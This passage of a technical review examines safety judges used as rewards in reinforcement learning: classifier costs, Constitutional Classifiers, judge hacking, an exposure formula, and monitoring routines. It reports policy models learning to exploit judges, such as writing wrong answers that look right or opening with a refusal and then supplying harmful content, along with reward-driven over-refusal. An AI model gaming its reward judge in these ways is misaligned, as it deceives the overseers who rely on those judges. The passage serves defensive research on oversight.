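The paper also has one of the few results for a 2026 frontier model. The researchers compared several judges with human annotations and chose Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.95). This is far better than the results for older general judges on companion chats. But the judge was given the harm each dialogue was designed to provoke, so it only had to decide whether that harm occurred. A judge in a reward pipeline usually doesn't have that information.

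These results suggest that a practical approach is to have a strong general judge label the examples and train a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute. The classifier will tend to repeat the judge's misses, so people still need to check a sample. The results don't show whether Claude Sonnet 5 would beat CompanionGuard, because kappa on whole dialogues and macro-F1 on 13 categories measure different things.

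Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders in a similar way, on 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses labelled by a vote of seven judges. The judges disagreed a great deal, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for several raters) of only 0.23, so the researchers also trained on a filtered set that kept a response only if every judge called it safe or at least five called it harmful. Filtering raised kappa to about 0.8 but discarded 45% of the data. The discarded responses were the contested ones, which are often the ones a reward judge most needs to get right.

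### Building a classifier from written rules

For some hazards, developers can't easily collect real examples. Few people can write or recognise detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and storing many such texts would be dangerous. To address this, Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about which content is allowed. For example, one rule lets Claude help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain chemical weapons.

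Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Its classifier reads each response together with the prompt, because some responses look harmless alone. To save money, a linear probe on the model's activations checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The probe and the classifier make fairly different errors, so combining their scores works better than using either alone. The added cost fell to about 1%.

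People trying to break the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design (0.019 per thousand) and 1 in 198,000 on the new one (0.005 per thousand). Chance could explain the difference, because with only one discovery, the new design's true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand. The size of the fall in refusals depends on which version of the older design is used for comparison. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% published for the original and 0.073% for the researchers' rebuilt version.

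Anthropic uses these classifiers as filters, and the tests measured resistance to determined users, not recall on the ordinary responses of a model in training. Turning rules into examples could still work for a reward judge, particularly if specialists write the rules and check the examples. The probe is less suitable because training a model against it can change the activations the probe reads.

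### What each verdict costs

Jeon and colleagues timed the models on a machine with eight older graphics processors, rented at $22.03 an hour. Ettin-150M judged up to 245 conversations per second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard 4.

We can apply these figures to a training run with 76,800 responses, as in Lee and colleagues. For the general judges, suppose each verdict uses 1,500 input tokens for the policy and conversation and 30 output tokens, charged at the prices Jeon and colleagues list.

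| Judge | Approximate cost for 76,800 verdicts |
|---|---|
| Ettin-150M, rented machine | $2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted | $130 |
| Llama Guard 4, rented machine | $360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hosted | $380 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hosted, with 500 tokens of reasoning | $960 |

The table shows that cost is a weak reason to choose a less accurate judge for a run of this size. The sums are small compared with the harm a bad reward could do and the work of collecting tens of thousands of labels. The table doesn't show that a hosted general judge is usually cheaper, because Llama Guard 4 would probably cost much less on newer hardware with better software.

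A judge's speed can matter more than its cost. Each training step in such a run produces 256 responses, which Ettin-150M could judge in about a second. Llama Guard 4 would need more than three minutes on the same machine, and the hardware training the policy model might sit idle during that time. A developer can shorten the wait by running several copies of the judge or sending requests to a hosted model in parallel.

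Cost matters much more for a filter, which has to check everything a popular chatbot writes. Anthropic found that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raised running costs by about 25%. OpenAI has used up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches, and uses small classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner reads. Larger training runs have similar costs and can use the same method.

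The classifiers that are cheapest to run also read less of the conversation. Jeon and colleagues' encoders read only the last question and answer. When the harm was spread over several harmless-looking exchanges, the smaller encoder missed 51% of it and the larger one missed 12%. The larger encoder also flagged nearly three times as many responses overall, so its higher recall came partly from flagging more readily.

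Another drawback of hosted judges is that their owners can change or withdraw them. If the judge changes during a training run, so does the reward, and the developer can no longer rely on error rates measured beforehand. For this reason, *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a specialist judge of psychological safety, argues for a local model with a fixed version. *JailbreakBench* (2024) made the same choice with a general judge. After comparing general models and dedicated classifiers against human labels, it chose the open model Llama 3 70B over GPT-4, which had performed similarly but was expensive and subject to change. A developer can therefore have a stable judge without giving up the flexibility of a general one.

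### Matching the judge to the task

For most developers starting a new pipeline, a strong general judge or a policy-reading model is the better first choice. Either can be tested as soon as the policy is written, and the labels collected for the test can later help train a classifier. A dedicated classifier becomes more attractive once the policy is stable and the developer has enough good labels to train one.

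The evidence is thinnest for agents. *SafeSearch* used GPT-OSS-20B to score its agent's search queries and answers, but checked only the verdicts on answers against human labels, using 192 pairs. The recommendation below for agents therefore rests mainly on a general judge's ability to read a long and unfamiliar record, not on measured recall.

| Situation | Judge to try first | Main reason | Test before training |
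|---|---|---|---|
| New or changing policy | Policy-reading safety model or strong general judge | The developer can edit the rules without retraining | Reverse one rule and see whether the right verdicts change |
| Stable risk, very many verdicts | Dedicated classifier trained on the developer's own labels | It is fast and can be more accurate with enough good labels | Measure recall on the policy model's own responses |
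| An agent's actions | General judge that reads the full log | A classifier trained on chats may not recognise a harmful tool call | Plant known violations in long records |
| Specialist hazard | Dedicated classifier built from specialists' rules or labels | A general judge may not know which details are dangerous | Have specialists label responses that the classifier passes |
| A missed harm would be very serious | Both a dedicated classifier and a general judge | Each may catch harm that the other misses | Count how many of one judge's misses the other catches, and the false alarms it adds |

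## Training against the judge and watching for its missed harm

A judge's error rate can rise steeply during training, even though the judge stays the same, because the policy model's responses shift towards those the judge scores highly. A test before training therefore can't settle whether the judge is fit to provide the reward.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect in mathematics. Two small policy models answered school-level word problems, and a judge decided whether each solution was correct without seeing a reference answer. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a safety judge missing harm. Two of the judges, each with 7 billion parameters, started with fairly similar error rates. Qwen2.5 accepted 16% of the smaller policy model's wrong answers, and OLMo 2 accepted 27%. After 100 to 150 steps of training, they accepted 47% and 89%.

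The policy models had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. In one such answer, every step is correct except the last sum, where the model wrote 31 instead of 41. When a 3-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, its acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

The test before training was still useful, because judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less later (rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy model, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A developer can therefore use a fixed test to rule out a poor judge, but has to train a model against a good one to find out how many errors it will make as a reward.

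### Predicting which flaw takes hold first

Before that training run, a developer can at least estimate which of the judge's errors the policy model will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues use a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses of one kind in each training step:

> exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

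Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. One kind of harmful answer makes up 2% of them, and the judge passes it 60% of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of these answers that pass per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1. Another kind makes up 1%, and the judge passes it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 2.3. We would expect the first kind to spread sooner because training rewards it more often, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

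Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known flaws in judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy model produced these flaws on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on examples that contained the flaws at different rates. They then recorded each flaw's exposure and trained the model with GRPO against seven judges.

A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one that the policy model produced most often in only 2.

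Another run resembled the example above. The policy model produced one flaw in 2.1% of its responses and another in 0.6%, and the judge accepted them 61% and 90% of the time, respectively. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The more common flaw took hold first, at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153.

These experiments also show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy model will exploit a judge. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, the policy model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the seeded flaws much more often, but this barely affected its accuracy because ordinary answers almost never contain them.

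Exposure predicts only which flaw will spread first. In three of the four runs where the judge accepted the rarer flaw more readily, that flaw later replaced the more common one. Once most responses in a group share a flaw, the group's average score approaches that flaw's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often scores above average. A developer who fixes the most exposed flaw should therefore measure the others again.

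Nobody has shown that the formula works for safety. The judges graded mathematics, the researchers seeded the flaws, and three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. But a policy model can write harmful answers without seeding, and a labelled sample of its responses gives both rates in the formula for each kind of harm. The calculation takes almost no work once those labels exist, so it is worth using to decide which kinds of harm to watch most closely.

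### Four stages of testing a safety judge

The most direct evidence about safety comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with Jev as the safety judge. Jev is a specialised decision model that returns only probabilities, so most of their results apply to general judges only indirectly. They tested it in four stages:

1. Before training, fix the question and a confidence threshold.
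2. Compare the judge with human labels to see which way its errors run and whether other judges share them.
3. Train a policy model on the reward and measure whether the harm that the judge confidently passes grows.
4. Have people label responses from the end of training.

Confidence here means the larger of two probabilities, that the response is harmful and that it is harmless. The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were correct. A response with a 3% probability of harm therefore passes with a confidence of 0.97, which is a confident miss if the response is actually harmful.

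The second stage produced the result mentioned at the start: 30 confident misses among 267 harmful responses and no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had much the same problem. When the researchers set them to treat the same share of responses as uncertain, they confidently missed 29 and 33 harmful responses, respectively.

The judges also missed many of the same cases. Of the 30 that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3. Adding a dedicated classifier would therefore help with only about half of Jev's confident misses.

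Adding a one-sentence opinion, claim of authority or claim of safety to harmful responses changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts and none of its confident ones.

### The share of missed harm and its amount

During training, two other judges scored the responses for measurement only. Qwen3Guard was the main reference, and the open general model gpt-oss-120b was the second. The researchers compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The table gives Qwen3Guard's results for four Llama runs. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all responses to harmful prompts, and the last column is the share of the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed.

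| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful | Harmful and confidently passed | Share of harm confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

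Early in the first run, 10,000 responses to harmful prompts would have included 1,030 harmful ones, of which Jev would have confidently passed 148. Later in the run, they would have included 300, of which it would have confidently passed 54. Training reduced the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed, so the share it missed rose from about 14% to 18%.

A developer who tracked only the share of harm that Jev missed would think the judge was failing, while one who tracked only total harm would not notice that Jev confidently passed a third of the harm that remained in the second run. The share also rose in both yes/no runs, but there the amount of missed harm rose too, which means the policy model was moving towards harm that Jev missed.

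The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but the fall was statistically significant in only seven. The other four were inconclusive, and the researchers had people audit responses from two of them.

The reward design probably explains part of this good result. Lee and colleagues rewarded safety alone on harmful prompts and added a helpfulness score only on other prompts, so a plain refusal of a harmful prompt scored at least as high as a harmful answer that Jev missed. In a pipeline that also rewards helpfulness on harmful prompts, such as the product in the car example, the missed harmful answer outscores the refusal. These results therefore don't show that missed harm would shrink in that kind of pipeline.

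### Probabilities against yes-or-no rewards

The yes/no runs in the table used the same judge and question as the others and differed only in the reward, which was 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. Confidently passed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

Suppose Jev gives two responses probabilities of harm of 0.45 and 0.02. Under the yes/no reward, both earn 1, so training does not favor the second. Under the probability reward, they earn 0.55 and 0.98. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all eight responses to it earn the same reward. This happened on 92% of harmful prompts under the yes/no reward and on 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

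The policy model trained on yes/no rewards still looked safer on HarmBench. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully fell from 28.7% to about 16% in both runs, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

These results favour keeping the probability, but they come from two runs on one model, and the researchers didn't test a scale with three or five levels. When a general judge reasons before its verdict, its probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so a probability reward may behave much like a yes/no one.

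Only one set of runs used a general-purpose model to judge responses to harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini gave each of these responses a yes/no verdict, while Jev continued to score refusals on the other prompts. On Llama, the HarmBench figure fell to 6.0% and 7.7% in the two runs, but scores on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, ended slightly worse than before training. Confidently passed harm rose in both runs, though not significantly. On Qwen, confidently passed harm fell slightly, and the HarmBench figure dropped only from 24.0% to 17.0% and 19.7%.

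So a general judge can reduce harm when used as the reward, but less reliably than Jev's probability did on Qwen. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from its yes/no format. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. The measure of confident misses presumably still relied on Jev's probabilities, because GPT-4o-mini gave none. We can therefore learn little from the runs about harm that GPT-4o-mini missed and Jev would have caught.

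### Health prompts

After training, the researchers separated the medical and mental-health prompts from the rest and found that missed harm had risen more on the health prompts. In the two yes/no runs with Jev, confidently passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on health prompts and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the others. The same pattern appeared in the Llama runs that used GPT-4o-mini for some or all of the verdicts on harmful prompts. In all six runs, the rise was significant only on health prompts.

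This fits the earlier evidence that judges do worse when a dangerous answer looks like ordinary advice. But Lee and colleagues looked for the pattern after seeing the data, and each run had fewer than 60 harmful health prompts in its first 50 steps. Judgments from gpt-oss-120b, the second reference judge, showed no significant change on these prompts in any of the six runs. The result is still a reason for developers to measure health prompts separately when training a model that will answer questions about medicines.

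### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Rewarding safety alone made the policy models less useful. Llama trained on Jev's probability lost most comparisons with its starting version on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions. The researchers therefore tried also rewarding helpful answers to harmless and general prompts. The table gives the final results for Llama, with two runs for each reward. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful.

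| Reward | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 23%, 34% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 28%, 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25%, 33% |
| Jev's probability, uncertain cases sent to GPT-4o-mini | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17%, 26% |
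| Jev's probability, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59%, 53% |

The helpfulness score gave the best result overall. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, and the trained model beat its starting version on general instructions. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the wins. However, gpt-oss-120b judged those comparisons, and the researchers didn't check its choices against people's.

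Over-refusal remained a problem with the helpfulness score. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in one Llama run and fell in the other. On Qwen, they rose from 17.9% to 70.2% in one run and to 26.6% in the other. Because two runs of the same recipe can differ this much, a developer can't rely on a single run to show whether a reward causes over-refusal.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer safety-related questions about images. One of the rewards it tested scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. After training on that reward, 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's responses exploited it, as did 18.3% of a 32-billion-parameter model's. Training the smaller model on ambiguous cases raised its figure to 48.1%. Checking responses for keywords from a reference answer reduced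 the two models' figures on clear cases to 25.5% and 11.9%.

Those rewards used fixed rules instead of a model judge, and a larger model rather than people decided which responses counted as exploitation. The results still suggest that a larger policy model will reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it, and that borderline prompts are the first place to look for the remaining over-refusal.

### Escalating uncertain verdicts

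Pipelines often save money by letting a cheap judge decide the easy cases and sending the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. Jev's confidence threshold is 0.93. A response with a 40% probability of harm has a confidence of 0.60, so it goes to the stronger judge, while one with a 3% probability has a confidence of 0.97 and passes without a second check.

Escalating a cheap judge's uncertain choices to a stronger model can work well when the cheap judge is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev as the cheap judge to choose the better of two responses and sent its uncertain choices to GPT-6 Astra. The combination escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. On harder pairs from new sources, it matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but escalated 74% of them and saved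 only a quarter of the cost.

The confidence threshold should come from the developer's own data. Li and colleagues found that with about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy alone gave roughly a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy reduced that risk to about 5%. Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well when the wrong response was more elaborately written than the right one.

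Escalation can't correct a confident miss, where the first judge confidently rates a harmful response as safe, because that response is never sent to the stronger judge. Raising the confidence threshold reduces these misses but escalates more responses. On the human-labelled test, Lee and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.99 cut confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, while the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge rose from 19% to 63%.

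Even then, the stronger judge may make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive general models on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. When Jev made one of its most confident errors, the general models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Each company's more expensive model also repeated these errors, and escalating from Jev to an inexpensive model never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

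The two sets of results differ partly because the tasks do. In Li and colleagues' tests, the stronger judge gained most on problems it could solve by reasoning, such as mathematics and code. Many of Rao and Callison-Burch's tasks asked for a rating, and on those the judges' ratings agreed more with each other than with people's. Safety judging involves both kinds of task. A stronger judge may work out that a dose is dangerous, but it may apply the same standard of harm as a weaker judge.

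The safety evidence is closer to the second pattern. Jev confidently passed 10 responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the same one. When the researchers used Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b instead of people to identify the confident misses, GPT-4o-mini caught 23% to 65% of them, depending on the run.

Among the uncertain cases, where escalation applies, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of 9 harmful responses but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Those false alarms probably explain why refusals of harmless prompts rose to 49.7% and 39.3% in the escalation runs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, so a better second judge would reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues recommend using general judges to monitor training instead of adding them to the reward.

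### What people made of the confident misses

The 10 confident misses come from an audit at the end of two Llama runs, in which two people labelled 200 responses. They often disagreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and when they did, the researchers used one designated person's label. None of the 10 responses had a "harmful" label from both people, so neither person's view can settle whether those responses were harmful.

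The stronger judges may therefore have been right about some of the nine responses they passed. The audit is good evidence that these responses are borderline, but weak evidence that frontier models miss serious harm. The 30 confident misses found before training don't depend on this audit, since they come from a different set of human labels.

The audit also suggests that the reference judges greatly overstate the amount of missed harm. Of the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, only 8 had a final human label of "harmful". Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, 2 did. The true level of confidently passed harm may therefore be seven to nine times lower than the table of four Llama runs implies. When both judges labelled a response safe, people almost always agreed.

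A bias of this size matters less for comparing early and late training if it stays constant, but the audit can't show whether it did, because all 200 responses came from the last 50 steps. The audit also covered only runs that used Jev's probability, so people never checked the rise under yes/no rewards. Both policy models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might behave differently.

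### A monitoring routine

Monitoring has to use evidence from outside the judge. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on corrected versions of the mathematical answers that a judge had rejected. The judge's estimate of the share of wrong answers among those users would receive stayed at about 3%, while the true share rose as high as 32%. This was a single training run without reinforcement learning, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

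The following routine builds on Lee and colleagues' recommendations:

1. Freeze the judge's version, prompt and threshold.
2. Score the training responses with two reference judges that never affect the reward.
3. Track both the amount and the share of confidently passed harm, overall and for each important subject.
4. Have people label passed responses at several points in training.
5. Evaluate several checkpoints for harm, over-refusal and helpfulness.
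6. Repeat the tests after any change of judge.

Two runs with WildGuard as the reward show why one reference judge isn't enough. Confidently passed harm did not change significantly when Qwen3Guard was the reference judge. When gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge, the amount rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No one checked these responses by hand, so gpt-oss-120b could be wrong, but a developer using only Qwen3Guard would have had no reason to check them.

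Lee and colleagues suggest a rule for acting on these measurements. If the 95% interval for the change in confidently passed harm lies entirely below zero, training can continue. If it lies entirely above zero, the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. If it includes zero, or the second reference judge finds a significant rise, people should read the responses. They based the rule on the runs they report, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

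The human audit can use the same kind of sample as the test before training, made up mostly of responses that the training judge passed and a reference judge flagged, plus a smaller random sample of those that every judge passed. Since two reviewers can disagree as often as those in Lee and colleagues' study did, the developer should report results separately for responses that either reviewer called harmful and responses that both did.

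Results from a single checkpoint can also be misleading. The table shows the share of harmful answers on HarmBench at three points during some of the Llama runs, all of which started at 28.7%.

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict, run 2 | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Jev with escalation, run 1 | 51.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
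| Jev's probability with helpfulness, run 1 | 5.7% | 11.0% | 1.7% |

The first model was far more harmful at step 100 than before training, then recovered. The third was safest at step 200 and much less safe by the end. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain the deepest drops in safety. Keeping every checkpoint lets a developer choose a good one and return to it if missed harm starts to grow. A trial run at this scale takes about $2 in fees for Jev and six hours on one graphics processor, so a developer can do several before the main run.

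Changing the judge means repeating at least some of the tests. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues used it to rescore their 4,324 labelled responses for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in each dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses instead of 30. They kept the old threshold because it still met the 95% rule. Choosing it again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two responses. They then trained new models against the new version.

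A developer who replaces the judge with a different model should repeat all four stages. If the judge is a general-purpose model, the developer should also repeat them after rewriting its prompt, because new instructions can change its verdicts as much as a new model can. The judge should also be retested when the policy model becomes more capable. Rajput and colleagues found that the same judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model's mistakes were harder to spot.
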